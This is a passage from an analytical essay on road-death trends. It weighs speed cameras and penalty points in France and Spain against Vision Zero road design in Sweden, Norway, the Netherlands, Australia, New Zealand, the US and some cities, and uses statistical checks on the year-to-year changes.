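The table gives deaths within 30 days of a crash in mainland France and in Spain, the other country where the evidence for enforcement is strong. The French figures up to 2009 come from ministers' answers to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, and the other figures are official counts.

| Year | France | Spain |
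|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8,253 | 5,517 |
| 2002 | 7,742 | 5,347 |
| 2003 | 6,126 | 5,399 |
| 2004 | 5,593 | 4,741 |
| 2005 | 5,318 | 4,442 |
| 2006 | 4,709 | 4,104 |
| 2007 | 4,620 | 3,823 |
| 2008 | 4,275 | 3,100 |
| 2009 | 4,273 | 2,714 |
| 2010 | 3,992 | 2,478 |
| 2011 | 3,963 | 2,060 |
| 2012 | 3,653 | 1,903 |
| 2013 | 3,268 | 1,680 |
| 2019 | 3,244 | 1,755 |
| 2024 | 3,193 | 1,785 |

French road deaths fell by 21% in 2003, but most of that fall came before the cameras were in use. Monthly figures from ONISR (2019), the national road safety observatory, which count deaths within six days of a crash, show 4,845 deaths from January to October 2003, compared with 6,144 in the same months of 2002. This drop accounts for 86% of the year's fall. By then drivers had been hearing about the cameras for months, and the government had raised the penalties for drink-driving and not wearing a seat belt.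 Drivers seem to have slowed down because they expected to be punished.

Blais and Carnis tried to separate these effects with a statistical model of monthly deaths from 2000 to 2011. Before the cameras, the average was 1.04 deaths per 100,000 people each month. They associate Chirac's announcement with a fall of 0.17 in this rate and the cameras with a further 0.13, and estimate that the two together saved more than 20,000 lives by the end of 2011. However, the new drink-driving penalties came so soon before the cameras that the model couldn't include both. The estimated effect of the cameras may therefore include some lives that the penalties saved.

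The average speed on secondary rural roads fell from 93 km/h in 2002 to 86 km/h in 2005, according to *Speed and Crash Risk* (2018), a report from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body. With Elvik's exponent of 4.6, the power model predicts 30% fewer deaths from that change, and deaths on those roads fell by 29%. The match is partly luck, since deaths would probably have fallen somewhat even if speeds had not changed.

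ITF estimates that the cameras reduced deaths on these roads by 25.5%, after allowing for a 13% fall from other causes. But deaths fell to 70.7% of their old level, and if they would have fallen to 87% without cameras, the cameras reduced deaths by about 19% (1 − 0.707/0.87).

The gains lasted, but progress stopped. France had 3,263 road deaths in 2025, almost exactly as many as in 2013 (Guénivet, Janes and colleagues, 2026, *L'accidentalité routière en France*). Speeding also became less extreme. On secondary rural roads, the share of fatal crashes attributable to driving more than 20 km/h over the limit fell from 25% in 2001 to 6% in 2010, while the share attributable to smaller excesses rose from 7% to 13% (Viallon and Laumon, cited by ITF). The cameras were evidently better at stopping extreme speeding than at making everyone keep to the limit.

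### Spain after 2006

Spain introduced penalty points on 1 July 2006. Most drivers start with 12 points and lose some for each serious offence, and those who run out lose their licence. Road deaths fell by 62% between 2005 and 2013. Ministerio del Interior (2026) says the system contributed decisively to reducing deaths. Spain's road deaths fell from 128 per million people in 2003, 25% above the European average, to 37 per million in 2024, 18% below it.

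The yearly figures don't support giving Spain's points system most of the credit for the fall in road deaths. Deaths had already been falling by about 9% a year from 2003 to 2005, and they fell by only about 7% a year over the next two years. The steepest fall, 19%, came in 2008, after a December 2007 reform of the criminal code made extreme speeding a crime and as the financial crisis began to keep people off the roads. Unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, so fewer people were commuting or could afford to drive for pleasure. Spain was also installing speed cameras throughout this period.

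In a 2010 study of the first 18 months that allowed for the state of the economy, Castillo-Manzano, Castro-Nuño and Pedregal estimated that the points system reduced highway deaths by about 12.6% and that this effect would last at least two years. The effect on injuries was gone within one year. If they are right, the points system helped Spain early on, but something else must explain most of the 62% fall.

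Spain has kept its gains too, but deaths were slightly higher in 2024 than in 2013. DGT (2026), the traffic authority, provisionally counted 1,119 deaths on roads outside towns in 2025, down from 1,154 the year before. Long-distance trips reached a record in 2025, so the risk per trip fell faster than the death count. The authorities also issued more than 6.1 million traffic fines in 2025, a record total that excludes Catalonia and the Basque Country, according to 52spain's *España supera los 6,1 millones de multas de tráfico en 2025*.

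### Why Sweden uses cameras

Sweden began installing speed cameras on a large scale in 2006 as part of Vision Zero. Belin compared its programme with that of the Australian state of Victoria. Victoria's authorities want drivers to feel that a camera could catch them anywhere at any time. They aim to fine a large share of speeders, expecting them to slow down and warn their friends.

Swedish officials put speed cameras on dangerous stretches of road where people drive too fast and that nobody plans to rebuild, and they make sure everyone knows where the cameras are. They want to lower speeds there and make keeping to the limit feel normal, and they treat fines as an undesirable side effect.

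Belin concludes that Victoria's approach looks better in a cost-benefit analysis. ITF provides some evidence for this, reporting that high-level speeding accounts for only 7% of injury crashes in Melbourne, Victoria's capital, but 24 to 34% in other large Australian cities, which use mobile cameras less effectively. But Swedish officials had reasons beyond efficiency for their choice, such as keeping the cameras legitimate in the public's eyes.

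Swedish speed cameras provide some of the protection of a median barrier at a much lower price, by reducing the harm when someone makes a mistake. French cameras do this too, and deaths per 100 injury crashes fell from 7.0 before the French programme to 6.0 after it. France also put up a sign about a kilometre before each fixed camera. The Safe System and the older approach therefore use much of the same equipment and differ mainly in emphasis. Anyone comparing their results has to decide whether a signposted camera counts as design or enforcement, and the answer could change which approach looks better.

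### How enforcement fails

The effect of enforcement depends on keeping it up. Oregon laid off about a third of its highway police in February 2003 because of a budget crisis. DeAngelo and Hansen found that deaths and injuries then rose significantly, most clearly in good weather outside towns, where drivers are freest to speed. Hu and Cicchino estimated that in 14 American cities that had switched off their red-light cameras, fatal crashes caused by drivers running red lights were 30% more common than they would have been with the cameras on. A median barrier also needs repairs, but it works without police present.

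Enforcement also needs public consent. French cameras brought in about €1 billion in 2017 (Salathé, 2019, *Speed management in France*). Although 92% of the money went to road safety, many drivers saw the cameras as a tax. The next year the government lowered the limit on most two-lane rural roads to 80 km/h, which Carnis (2022) estimates saved more than 330 lives in 18 months. Anger at the new limit fed into the gilets jaunes protests that began that November. By January 2019, vandals had disabled about 60% of the country's fixed cameras, according to the interior minister.

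Courts can also end a programme. Charlotte, North Carolina, began using speed cameras on 14 main roads in 2004, and crashes fell by about 13% relative to comparison roads. The city stopped in 2006, after a court ruled that the state constitution reserved the fines for public schools.

Even perfect enforcement would leave many deaths, because the threat of a fine can't deter a mistake. Guénivet and colleagues report that, among people presumed responsible for fatal crashes in France in 2025, speed was recorded as a factor for 29% and alcohol for 21%, so enforcement could still achieve a lot. But inattention was a factor for 13% and sudden illness for 11%, and penalties can't prevent sudden illness.

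## Results in the early adopters: Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands

France and Spain cut road deaths quickly with policing, but deaths then stopped falling. Sweden and the Netherlands began redesigning their roads in the late 1990s and Norway in 2001, so the results for these three countries cover a longer period. Yearly road deaths have since fallen by 62% in Sweden, 69% in Norway and 45% in the Netherlands.

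The table gives yearly deaths, with deaths per 100,000 people in brackets. The latest Swedish figures come from Trafikanalys, and the Norwegian count for 2024 is from Statistics Norway's *Road traffic accidents involving personal injury* (2025). The other figures are also official counts.

| Year | Sweden | Norway | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 787 (9.4) | 398 (9.5) | 1,485 (10.1) |
| 1990 | 772 (9.0) | 332 (7.8) | 1,376 (9.2) |
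| 1997 | 541 (6.1) | 303 (6.9) | 1,235 (7.9) |
| 2000 | 591 (6.7) | 341 (7.6) | 1,166 (7.3) |
| 2005 | 440 (4.9) | 224 (4.8) | 817 (5.0) |
| 2010 | 266 (2.8) | 208 (4.3) | 640 (3.9) |
| 2015 | 259 (2.6) | 117 (2.3) | 621 (3.7) |
| 2020 | 204 (2.0) | 93 (1.7) | 610 (3.5) |
| 2022 | 227 (2.2) | 116 (2.1) | 745 (4.2) |
| 2024 | 213 (2.0) | 87 (1.6) | 675 (3.8) |
| 2025 | 203 (1.9) | 106 (1.9) | |

The first two Dutch figures are too low because before 1996 the Netherlands counted only the deaths that police recorded. Since then, Dutch statisticians have added deaths found in other records, such as death certificates. Dutch police still miss around 10 to 15% of deaths, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

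The next table gives the average yearly change in deaths. The starting point is 1997 for Sweden and the Netherlands, and 2000, the last full year before adoption, for Norway. The Dutch figure for the decade before 1997 uses police counts for both the first and last years.

| Country | Decade before | First decade after | Since then | Whole period after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | −3.7% | −1.4% | −4.6% | −3.4% |
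| Norway | +0.3% | −4.8% | −4.4% | −4.6% |
| Netherlands | −2.4% | −4.4% | −0.9% | −2.2% |

Road deaths in Sweden have fallen no faster since the vote on Vision Zero than they did in the ten years before it. The decline sped up a lot in Norway. In the Netherlands, it sped up for ten years and then almost stopped.

The "before" column depends heavily on its starting year. Swedish deaths fell by 2.2% a year counting from 1982, but by 6.2% counting from the peak in 1989. The Norwegian figure is distorted by its end year, 2000, when deaths were unusually high. A trend line through all the years from 1970 to 2000 gives a fall of 2.1% a year, and one through 2001 to 2019 gives 6.1%. Norway's improvement therefore looks real, but whether Sweden's decline sped up or slowed down depends on the starting year chosen.

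### Sweden

Swedish road deaths hardly changed in the six years after parliament adopted Vision Zero. They rose from 541 in 1997 to 591 in 2000 and were still at 529 in 2003. In 1998 the government set its first interim target, to halve deaths from their 1996 level to at most 270 in 2007. In 1999 it responded to the lack of progress with an eleven-point programme that included spending on the most dangerous roads. But 471 people died in 2007, 74% more than the target allowed.

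One explanation is that roads take a long time to rebuild, and Sweden still had few 2+1 roads in 2003. Traffic was also growing again after the recession of the early 1990s, as Belin and colleagues had expected.

The large fall came between 2003 and 2010, when Sweden's road deaths halved from 529 to 266, an average fall of 9.4% a year. By then the state was building median barriers on many more roads. It began installing speed cameras on a large scale in 2006 and reviewing speed limits across the rural network in 2008. New cars with stability control were also replacing older ones.

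But the steepest part of that fall came after 2007, during the financial crisis, when people drove less. Spain relied much more on penalties and had its own steepest falls in the same years. Trafikanalys has also systematically excluded suicides since 2010, so some of the drop from 358 deaths in 2009 to 266 in 2010 comes from the change in counting. The change has little effect on the long-term trend. Even if the 2025 count left out 25 suicides that the old method would have included, the average fall since 1997 would still be 3.0% a year instead of 3.4%.

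Progress then stopped for most of a decade. Deaths averaged 283 a year in 2010–2013 and 263 in 2014–2017, then jumped to 324 in 2018. They fell to 221 in 2019, one above the 2020 target of 220, so Sweden would probably have come close to the target even without the pandemic. Deaths were at or below 220 in 2021, 2024 and 2025, but not in 2022 or 2023.

Sweden's 203 road deaths in 2025 were the fewest since the Second World War, one below the previous low in 2020. Its road death rate in 2025 was also the lowest in the EU. The European Commission lists Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Poland and Romania as on track to halve deaths by 2030, but not Sweden. Countries with high death rates can still make the cheap improvements that Sweden made long ago, but this would not explain Denmark's progress, because its rate is almost as low as Sweden's.

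Official assessments of whether Sweden will meet its 2030 target are inconsistent. *Follow-up of transport policy objectives 2025* (Trafikanalys, 2025) calls halving road deaths by 2030 realistic if current trends continue, but elsewhere judges that deaths and serious injuries are not falling fast enough to meet the 2030 targets. The optimistic passage cites a drop from 229 deaths in 2023 to 210 in 2024, though Trafikanalys has since revised the 2024 figure to 213. To meet the target, deaths would have to keep falling by about 8% a year, a rate Sweden has sustained for several years in a row only in the 2000s.

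Injuries that the police classify as severe are falling as well. Trafikanalys counted 1,529 in 2025, down from 1,597 in 2024. (The cover of its summary prints the 2024 figure as the one for 2025.)

Both the number and the ages of people killed on Swedish roads have changed. In the late 1980s about 12% of them were children, or roughly 100 a year. In 2025 nine children died, none of them in a car. People aged 65 or over made up 39% of the deaths that year, though they are about a fifth of the population.

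Of the 203 who died, 99 were in cars, 9 were in lorries or buses, 28 were on motorcycles, 27 were walking and 25 were cycling. Only 11 of the cyclists had collided with a motor vehicle. The others fell, or hit another cyclist or something else, so neither a median barrier nor a better car would have helped them.

Most deaths in vehicles now happen on roads without barriers. In 2025, deaths were most common on roads with speed limits of 70 and 80 km/h, and few people died on the roads with the highest limits. This fits what the engineers intended, since they have rebuilt the fastest roads.

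### Norway

Norway adopted Vision Zero in 2001 and acted on speed first. That year the road authority lowered the speed limit on about 1,130 km of road where it expected the most deaths and serious injuries. Building 2+1 roads took longer because most Norwegian main roads must be widened to fit the layout. By the end of 2018 the country had built 340 km of the 1,340 km that planners thought suitable. It built motorways faster, added speed cameras, and in 2005 began in-depth investigations of fatal crashes.

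Road deaths in Norway fell by 73% between 2000 and 2020, from 341 to 93, while traffic grew by roughly a third, so the risk of death per kilometre fell by about 80%. The four-year average of people killed or seriously injured fell for 22 years in a row, until 2023. Nævestad and colleagues report that Norway had Europe's lowest rate of road deaths per person for nine years running.

In *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019* (2022), Rune Elvik and Alena Høye of Norway's transport research institute tried to work out where the improvement came from. They first fitted a smooth trend line through the yearly counts to remove chance variation. On that line, deaths fell by 68.6%, serious injuries by 50.5% and the two combined by 54.1%.

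They then took each factor in turn and estimated how many people would have died or suffered serious injuries without it. In 2010, for example, the trend line gives 982 people killed or seriously injured. Without the safety work done on roads since 2000, they estimate that there would have been 1,059. The ratio of the two is

982 / 1,059 ≈ 0.927,

so this work prevented about 7% of the deaths and serious injuries that would otherwise have happened that year.

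The next step is to combine the factors. Suppose three factors leave 90%, 80% and 70% of injuries respectively. Multiplying these gives 0.504, a reduction of 49.6%. Since factors can overlap, as lane-keeping and median barriers do, Elvik and Høye also used two more cautious formulas. The first raises the product to the power of the strongest factor:

1 − 0.504^0.7 ≈ 38%.

The second formula raises it to the power of 0.56, the product of the two strongest factors (0.7 × 0.8), and gives 32%. These exponents are a convention, and nobody has measured them for these factors, so the three formulas are best used to see how much the answer varies.

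*Explaining the decline in traffic fatalities and serious injuries in Norway* (Elvik and Høye, 2021) estimates that the factors explain 59% of the decline, with a range of 54 to 64%. Elvik's seminar presentation of the study, *Explaining the decline in killed and seriously injured road users in Norway*, gives a wider range of 43 to 74%. It also splits the explained part as follows.

| Factor | Share of the explained decline |
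|---|---|
| Lower speeds | 22.2% |
| Road improvements | 21.2% |
| Safer cars | 16.5% |
| Lower risk among young and old drivers | 11.3% |
| More seat belt use | 7.7% |
| Legislation and enforcement | 7.6% |
| Fewer injured children | 6.0% |
| Lower risk among young car passengers | 4.6% |
| More bicycle helmets | 2.8% |

These are shares of the explained part of Norway's decline, so even lower speeds account for only about 13% of the total.

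Some of the factors themselves need explaining. Between 2001 and 2018, the risk for drivers aged 18 to 24 fell from 4.5 times that of middle-aged drivers to 2.1 times. Elvik and Høye think this may be partly because young people drive less. Lower speed is the most important case, because drivers may slow down in response to more cameras, higher fines, lower limits or heavier traffic. The 7.6% for legislation and enforcement may therefore understate the effect of policing.

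The spread of safer cars is easier to trace. In Norway, cars with stability control accounted for about 10% of the distance driven in 2000 and 89% in 2019. For cars with side airbags, the share rose from under 2% to 86%. Norway has no major carmaker, so it got much of this benefit from foreign manufacturers and international rules, and would have got it without Vision Zero.

Studies in 1991 and 2019 indicate that the police were recording a smaller share of serious injuries in 2019, which makes the decline look larger than it was. Elvik and Høye assume that the police record every death.

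Elvik's chart shows lower reporting separately. The trend line falls by 800 people killed or seriously injured, from 1,479 in 2000 to 679 in 2019. The chart attributes about 470 of these (the 59%) to the factors in the table and about 200 to lower reporting, leaving 130 unexplained. If this is right, a quarter of the recorded improvement never happened, and the true fall was closer to 40% than 54%. The figure of 200 is rough because it rests on only two studies. Lower reporting doesn't affect the fall in deaths.

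Elvik and Høye left out several factors for lack of data, including safety work on municipal roads, better emergency care and changes in drink-driving, so they think their study underestimates what safety measures contributed. They also stress that nobody can rerun history without one of the factors, and call their estimates "educated guesses, at best".

### What one bad year shows

On 1 January 2026 the Norwegian road authority, Statens vegvesen, announced that 111 people had died on the roads in 2025, 24 more than the year before. The transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, was "very concerned", according to Lokmat Times' *Traffic deaths in Norway spike in 2025* (2026). The authority has since lowered the count to 106, according to its press release *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år* (2026). That is still 22% more than the confirmed count of 87 for 2024.

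To see whether chance could explain it, suppose deaths happen independently at a constant underlying rate. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean of 100, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, so about two years in three would have between 90 and 110 deaths even if nothing about the roads changed.

For the difference between two years, the variances add up:

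z = (106 − 87) / √(106 + 87) = 19 / 13.9 ≈ 1.37.

A gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time if the underlying risk were the same in both years. With the preliminary figure of 111, the probability is 9% (z = 1.71). Neither result is strong evidence that Norwegian roads became more dangerous.

We also cannot conclude that nothing changed. The comparison uses only two single years of data, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in risk runs from a fall of 8% to a rise of 62%.

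Norway had unusually few road deaths in 2024, so regression to the mean alone would probably have raised the count in 2025. Statistics Norway gives an average of 97 deaths a year for 2020–2024. The 106 deaths in 2025 are only 0.8 standard deviations above that average, which is within normal variation.

The Poisson calculation slightly underestimates how much the yearly total varies by chance, because it treats each death as a separate event. A single bus crash can add a dozen deaths to a year's total. In 2025, 106 people died in 96 crashes. If ten of those crashes killed two people each and the rest killed one, the variance is 86 × 1² + 10 × 2² = 126 instead of 106, and any other split of the deaths makes it larger.

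Larger counts give a clearer answer. The number of people severely injured rose from 578 in 2024 to 645 in 2025, according to Rizvi (2026), in *Flere dør i trafikken*. Adding the deaths gives 665 and 751 people killed or seriously injured, so

z = (751 − 665) / √(751 + 665) ≈ 2.3.

Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, or somewhat more often once we allow for crashes that hurt several people. So 2025 was probably a worse year than 2024, but the evidence comes mainly from the injuries, not the deaths that alarmed the minister. The police record only some injuries, so a change in reporting could also have contributed to the gap.

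Norway had 106 road deaths in both 2017 and 2025. If deaths had kept falling by 6.1% a year, there would have been about 64 in 2025, a fall of 40%. The 95% interval for the change between those years runs from a fall of 24% to a rise of 31%, so chance can't plausibly explain why deaths didn't fall by 40%. Norway's rapid decline has stopped, and this longer comparison is better evidence of that than the change from 2024 to 2025 that people worried about.

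The headlines in 2026 have swung in the same way. Sundby (2026), in *Ulykker på veiene*, reported 95 deaths by 1 October, the highest count by that date in ten years. By the end of October the count was 98, compared with 93 a year earlier, which is too small a difference to indicate a trend.

The same test shows that some changes are too large to be luck. Swedish deaths rose from 252 in 2017 to 324 in 2018, which gives a z of 3.0. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 300 comparisons. Deaths then fell by 103 the next year, though Sweden's roads had changed little. Weather, the economy and the amount of motorcycling can all affect a year's deaths with little connection to policy. A government that judges its programme by one year's figure may therefore reward or punish officials for changes they did not cause.

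Norway is far from its targets. It would have to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured by about 14% every year to get from 751 in 2025 to its limit of 350 in 2030. *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), from the Norwegian road safety council Trygg Trafikk, estimated before the final figures came out that the number was about 200 above the path to the target. Unlike Sweden, Norway has also set a date for reaching zero road deaths, which Statens vegvesen's *Trafikksikkerhetsutviklingen 2023* gives as 2050.

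Many of the recent deaths are of a kind that a system designed for ordinary mistakes handles badly. High speed contributed to 33% of fatal crashes in 2025, alcohol or drugs to 25%, and conditions on or around the road to 20%. Twenty-four motorcyclists died. Trygg Trafikk wants stricter rules, such as raising the minimum age for light motorcycles from 16 to 18 and banning apps that warn drivers of police checks.

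### The Netherlands

The Dutch put Sustainable Safety into practice through an agreement that national and local governments signed in 1997. Over the next ten years, road authorities set a limit of 30 km/h on most residential streets and 60 km/h on more than half of minor rural roads. To afford so many low-speed zones, they often added little more than signs and a few humps. They also built many roundabouts and moved mopeds in towns from cycle paths onto the carriageway. The police set up special traffic teams, which increased checks on speeding, alcohol and seat belts.

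Road deaths in the Netherlands fell from 1,235 in 1997 to 791 in 2007. In 2011, Wendy Weijermars and Fred Wegman assessed these ten years of the country's Sustainable Safety policy, which their own institute, SWOV, had devised. They found that most of the individual measures had reduced casualties. They estimated that the measures together prevented 300 to 400 deaths in 2007 and 1,600 to 1,700 between 1998 and 2007.

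The estimate that the measures prevented 300 to 400 road deaths in the Netherlands in 2007 depends on how many there would have been without them, which nobody can observe. It implies a figure of around 1,090 to 1,190. If deaths had stayed at their 1997 level, there would have been 1,235, and the measures would have prevented 444. If deaths had kept falling by 2.4% a year, as they had in the decade before 1997, there would have been about 970, and the measures would have prevented fewer than 180.

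Both comparisons are crude, because the first assumes no other progress and the second assumes that the old measures would have kept producing the same gains. But given the range, a reader could reasonably halve the published figure. The package also included policing and safer cars, so we can't use the estimate to work out how many lives the road design saved.

Almost half of the ten-year fall in Dutch road deaths came in a single year, when deaths dropped from 1,088 in 2003 to 881 in 2004. That drop is too large to be explained by chance alone (z = 4.7). A gradual programme of rebuilding streets doesn't normally reduce deaths so suddenly, so something else probably helped.

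Dutch road deaths reached a low of 570 in both 2013 and 2014. They rose to 745 in 2022 and were 675 in 2024. The Dutch death rate per person is now about twice that of Sweden or Norway, although the three rates were almost equal in 2005.

Cyclists account for more than half of the increase in Dutch road deaths. Their deaths rose from 184 in 2013 to 246 in 2024, after a peak of 291 in 2022. Deaths among everyone else rose from 386 to 429. In 2017, for the first time, more cyclists died than people in cars. Most cyclists killed are elderly. The Dutch population is ageing, and electric bicycles let older people ride farther and faster.

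Sustainable Safety does much to protect cyclists by separating them from fast traffic, but it does less to prevent the crashes that now cause most of their serious injuries. Cyclists make up roughly 70% of those seriously injured on Dutch roads, and most of them were in crashes that involved no motor vehicle. They hit a kerb or a bollard, collided with another bicycle, or lost their balance while getting on or off. A fall like this involves far less energy than a car crash, but it can easily break an 80-year-old's hip.

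Road authorities can remove bollards, widen cycle paths and make kerbs less steep. These changes are cheap, but a great many places need them, and police often have no record of where people fell. Helmets would prevent many of the head injuries, but few Dutch cyclists wear one, and the national cyclists' union opposes making them compulsory because it expects people would then cycle less.

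## Results where adoption came later: Australia, New Zealand, the United States and cities

Governments in Australia, New Zealand and the United States describe their road safety policies in much the same words as Sweden does, but their death rates are far higher. The table gives the latest full-year figures. The Australian count comes from the National Road Safety Data Hub's *Key figures for September 2026* (2026), and the American count is a federal estimate reported in Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026).

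| Place | Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2025 | 203 | 1.9 |
| Norway | 2025 | 106 | 1.9 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | 675 | 3.8 |
| EU | 2025 | about 19,400 | 4.3 |
| Australia | 2025 | 1,306 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 2024 | about 290 | 5.4 |
| United States | 2025 | about 36,640 | 10.7 |

### Australia

Australian transport ministers adopted the Safe System in 2004. Their strategy for 2011–2020 aimed to cut deaths by at least 30%, but deaths fell by 23%, from an average of 1,426 a year in 2008–2010 to 1,097 in 2020. The current strategy aims for at most 571 deaths in 2030, half the average for 2018–2020. It also aims for no deaths by 2030 in city centres, on national highways, or among children aged seven and under.

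Road deaths in Australia have risen every year since 2020. They reached 1,129 in 2021, 1,306 in 2025 and 1,334 in the year to September 2026, an increase too large to be chance. The Australian Automobile Association (2026), a federation of motoring clubs, calculated that the total for the year to March 2026 was 484 above a steady path to the target of 571 deaths by 2030. To get from 1,306 to the target, deaths would have to fall by about 15% every year, compared with the average of 9.4% a year that Sweden achieved during its best period.

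Australian road deaths increased by 16% between 2021 and 2025, and population growth explains about half of that rise. Deaths per 100,000 people increased by only about 7%, from 4.4 to 4.7, and have hardly changed since 2023. Australian roads seem to have become somewhat more dangerous early in the decade and stayed that way. This is a poor result, but less alarming than AfMA's headline *Road toll rises for 37th month as safety strategy falls short* suggests.

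Australia had 148 more road deaths in the year to September 2026 than in the year to September 2022. Pedestrians and cyclists accounted for 70 of the 148, although they made up only 15% of deaths in the earlier year. Fatal crashes on streets with limits of 50 km/h or less rose from 137 to 199, while those on roads with a 100 km/h limit fell from 358 to 324. This may be partly because councils lowered some speed limits, so crashes on those streets are now counted under a lower limit. The recent figures also include many more crashes with no recorded speed limit.

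The Australasian College of Road Safety's *Five Years of Rising Road Trauma Signals Federal Leadership Failure* blames the national government for the rise. The government had not released its progress report for 2024 or published an action plan for the years after 2025. Without the report, nobody has to explain why the plan is failing, though the delay doesn't directly cause deaths. The previous strategy had a similar problem. Eight years into it, the Australian Automobile Association found that almost a quarter of the strategy's goals could not be measured. Other explanations for the rise include heavier vehicles, phones and fewer roadside breath tests since the pandemic, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

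The roads themselves are probably a large part of the problem. State governments set the speed limits, and most still allow 100 km/h on ordinary rural roads where cars can collide head-on, far above the 70 km/h in Sweden's original proposal. Victoria has put wire-rope barriers along many of its main rural roads and runs an unusually strict camera programme. It had 3.8 deaths per 100,000 people in the year to September 2026, compared with 5.5 in Queensland and 6.5 in Western Australia. But Victoria is smaller and more densely populated, so people there make fewer long trips on remote roads.

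### New Zealand

New Zealand's government adopted the Safe System in 2010. Road deaths fell to 253 in 2013, then rose to 378 in 2018. A new strategy, Road to Zero, took effect in 2020 and aimed to cut deaths and serious injuries by 40% by 2030, mainly through median barriers, cameras and lower speed limits. Road authorities lowered limits on many rural highways and city streets, which they could do quickly and cheaply. They built median barriers much more slowly than planned, and 341 people died in 2023.

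After the election in October 2023, a coalition led by the National Party dropped Road to Zero and its target. The coalition's objectives put more weight on policing, especially of drink- and drug-driving. In 2024 it issued a rule that required road authorities to reverse by July 2025 many of the speed limit cuts made since 2020. The transport agency raised limits on 38 stretches of state highway without further consultation, and Auckland had to raise them on about 1,500 streets. Most 30 km/h limits outside schools now apply only when children are arriving or leaving.

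About 290 people died on New Zealand's roads in 2024, 15% fewer than in 2023. The rate of about 5.4 deaths per 100,000 people was the lowest since the 1920s. Ministers credited the police, who had greatly increased breath testing. Supporters of Road to Zero credited the lower speed limits, nearly all of which were still in force, and completed road safety work. A weak economy may also have reduced driving.

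The reversal of the speed limits had barely begun, so it can't have caused the fall, and the fall doesn't show that raising limits is safe. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 2023 and 2024 about 4% of the time, so some of the improvement is probably real. But one year of national figures isn't enough to tell how much of it came from breath tests and how much from speed limits.

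Comparing individual roads would be more informative. Auckland's transport agency lowered speed limits on a first group of roads in 2020 and reported that deaths on those roads fell by 30% over the next two years, while deaths on its other roads rose by 9%. The number of deaths was small, and the agency was assessing its own policy. Limits have since gone back up on some roads. If the lower limits saved lives, deaths should rise on those roads relative to roads where limits haven't gone back up.

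### The United States

The US transport department adopted the Safe System in January 2022 as part of its National Roadway Safety Strategy, which has a goal of zero deaths but no date for reaching it. Congress had just approved $5 billion over five years for local safety grants. In the first round, fewer than 40 of about 510 grants paid for construction, although those accounted for most of the money. States and local governments own nearly all American roads, so the federal government can offer money and regulate cars but can't lower the speed limit on a city street.

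US road deaths rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021. During the pandemic, people drove faster on emptier roads, fewer wore seat belts, and police in many places stopped fewer drivers. Deaths then fell every year, to about 36,640 in 2025. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a federal estimate of 16,750 for the first half of 2026, 2.5% below the same months of 2025, although Americans drove 0.8% farther. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a similar fall of 2%, but a higher total of 18,460, because the council also counts deaths on private property and deaths up to a year after the crash.

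So far the decline has only brought deaths back to about their level before the pandemic, with the 2025 total slightly above that for 2019. The 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles was also slightly above the record low of 1.08, set in 2014. Deaths began falling before cities could have built much with the new grants, so the federal strategy probably explains little of the decline.

An American is more than five times as likely as a Swede to die on the roads in a given year. Part of the gap is because Americans drive about twice as far per person, but the US also has nearly three times as many deaths per kilometre driven as Sweden (6.8 per billion kilometres, or 1.10 per 100 million miles).

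The United States is also regulating cars more slowly than Europe. In November 2026 the federal road safety agency gave carmakers two more years to put automatic emergency braking in every new car, which the EU already requires. According to Potter, the agency expects its rule to prevent 362 deaths once fully in effect. That is about 1% of annual road deaths, so the delay will barely change the comparison with Europe.

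### Oslo and Helsinki

Some cities have come much closer to zero than any country. In 1975, 41 people died in traffic in Oslo. In 2019 one did, and no pedestrians or cyclists died, according to *U.S. Vision Zero Cities* (2023), a study of American cities that made the same pledge. Oslo then had about 680,000 people. At the death rate of Boston, one of the safest large American cities, it would have had about 21 deaths.

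Oslo's government removed more than 700 parking spaces from the centre, closed some streets to through traffic and used the space for cycle lanes and seating. It also lowered speed limits, raised the charge for driving into the city and kept cars away from some schools.

Helsinki, which is about the same size, had no traffic deaths in the year from July 2024. In the 1980s, about 30 people a year died in traffic there. The city had been lowering its speed limits for decades, and more than half of its streets are now limited to 30 km/h. Its engineers also narrowed streets, planted trees beside them to slow drivers, and built better paths for walking and cycling. The city and the police added around 70 speed cameras. Good public transport keeps many people out of cars.

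One year near zero is weak evidence, however, because a city that averages four deaths a year will have one or none in about 9% of years even if nothing changes. Deaths in Halifax, Canada, rose from 11 to 20 in 2025. *Twenty deaths on our streets in 2025 is not 'favourable' progress* (Vision Zero Kjipuktuk-Halifax, 2026) calls this an 82% increase, but a rise that size can easily be chance.

The German inspection company DEKRA found 1,274 cities in 26 countries with at least one year without a traffic death. Many cities had such a year without any great effort. Streetsblog SF's *Why So Many Dangerous, Car-Dominated Cities Have ‘Achieved’ Vision Zero* (2024) points out that many American cities on the list have streets so dangerous that few people dare to walk or cycle.

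The long decline in the two Nordic capitals is much better evidence, because a fall from 30 or 40 deaths a year to a handful is too large to be chance. Safer cars and better medical care contributed, as they did everywhere in Europe.

A long run of years without a traffic death is also unlikely to be luck. Hoboken, a New Jersey city of about 60,000 people, has gone eight years without one, according to Streetsblog USA's *Where Cities are Investing, Vision Zero is Working* (2025). At Boston's death rate, Hoboken would average 1.9 deaths a year, or about 15 in eight years, and the chance of having none would be e^(−15), which is less than one in a million. Hoboken's streets are safer than Boston's, although Hoboken started with the advantages of being small and dense with few fast roads.

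### New York

After adopting Vision Zero in 2014, New York lowered its default speed limit from 30 to 25 mph, put speed cameras in 750 school zones and rebuilt many streets with protected cycle lanes and islands where pedestrians can wait.

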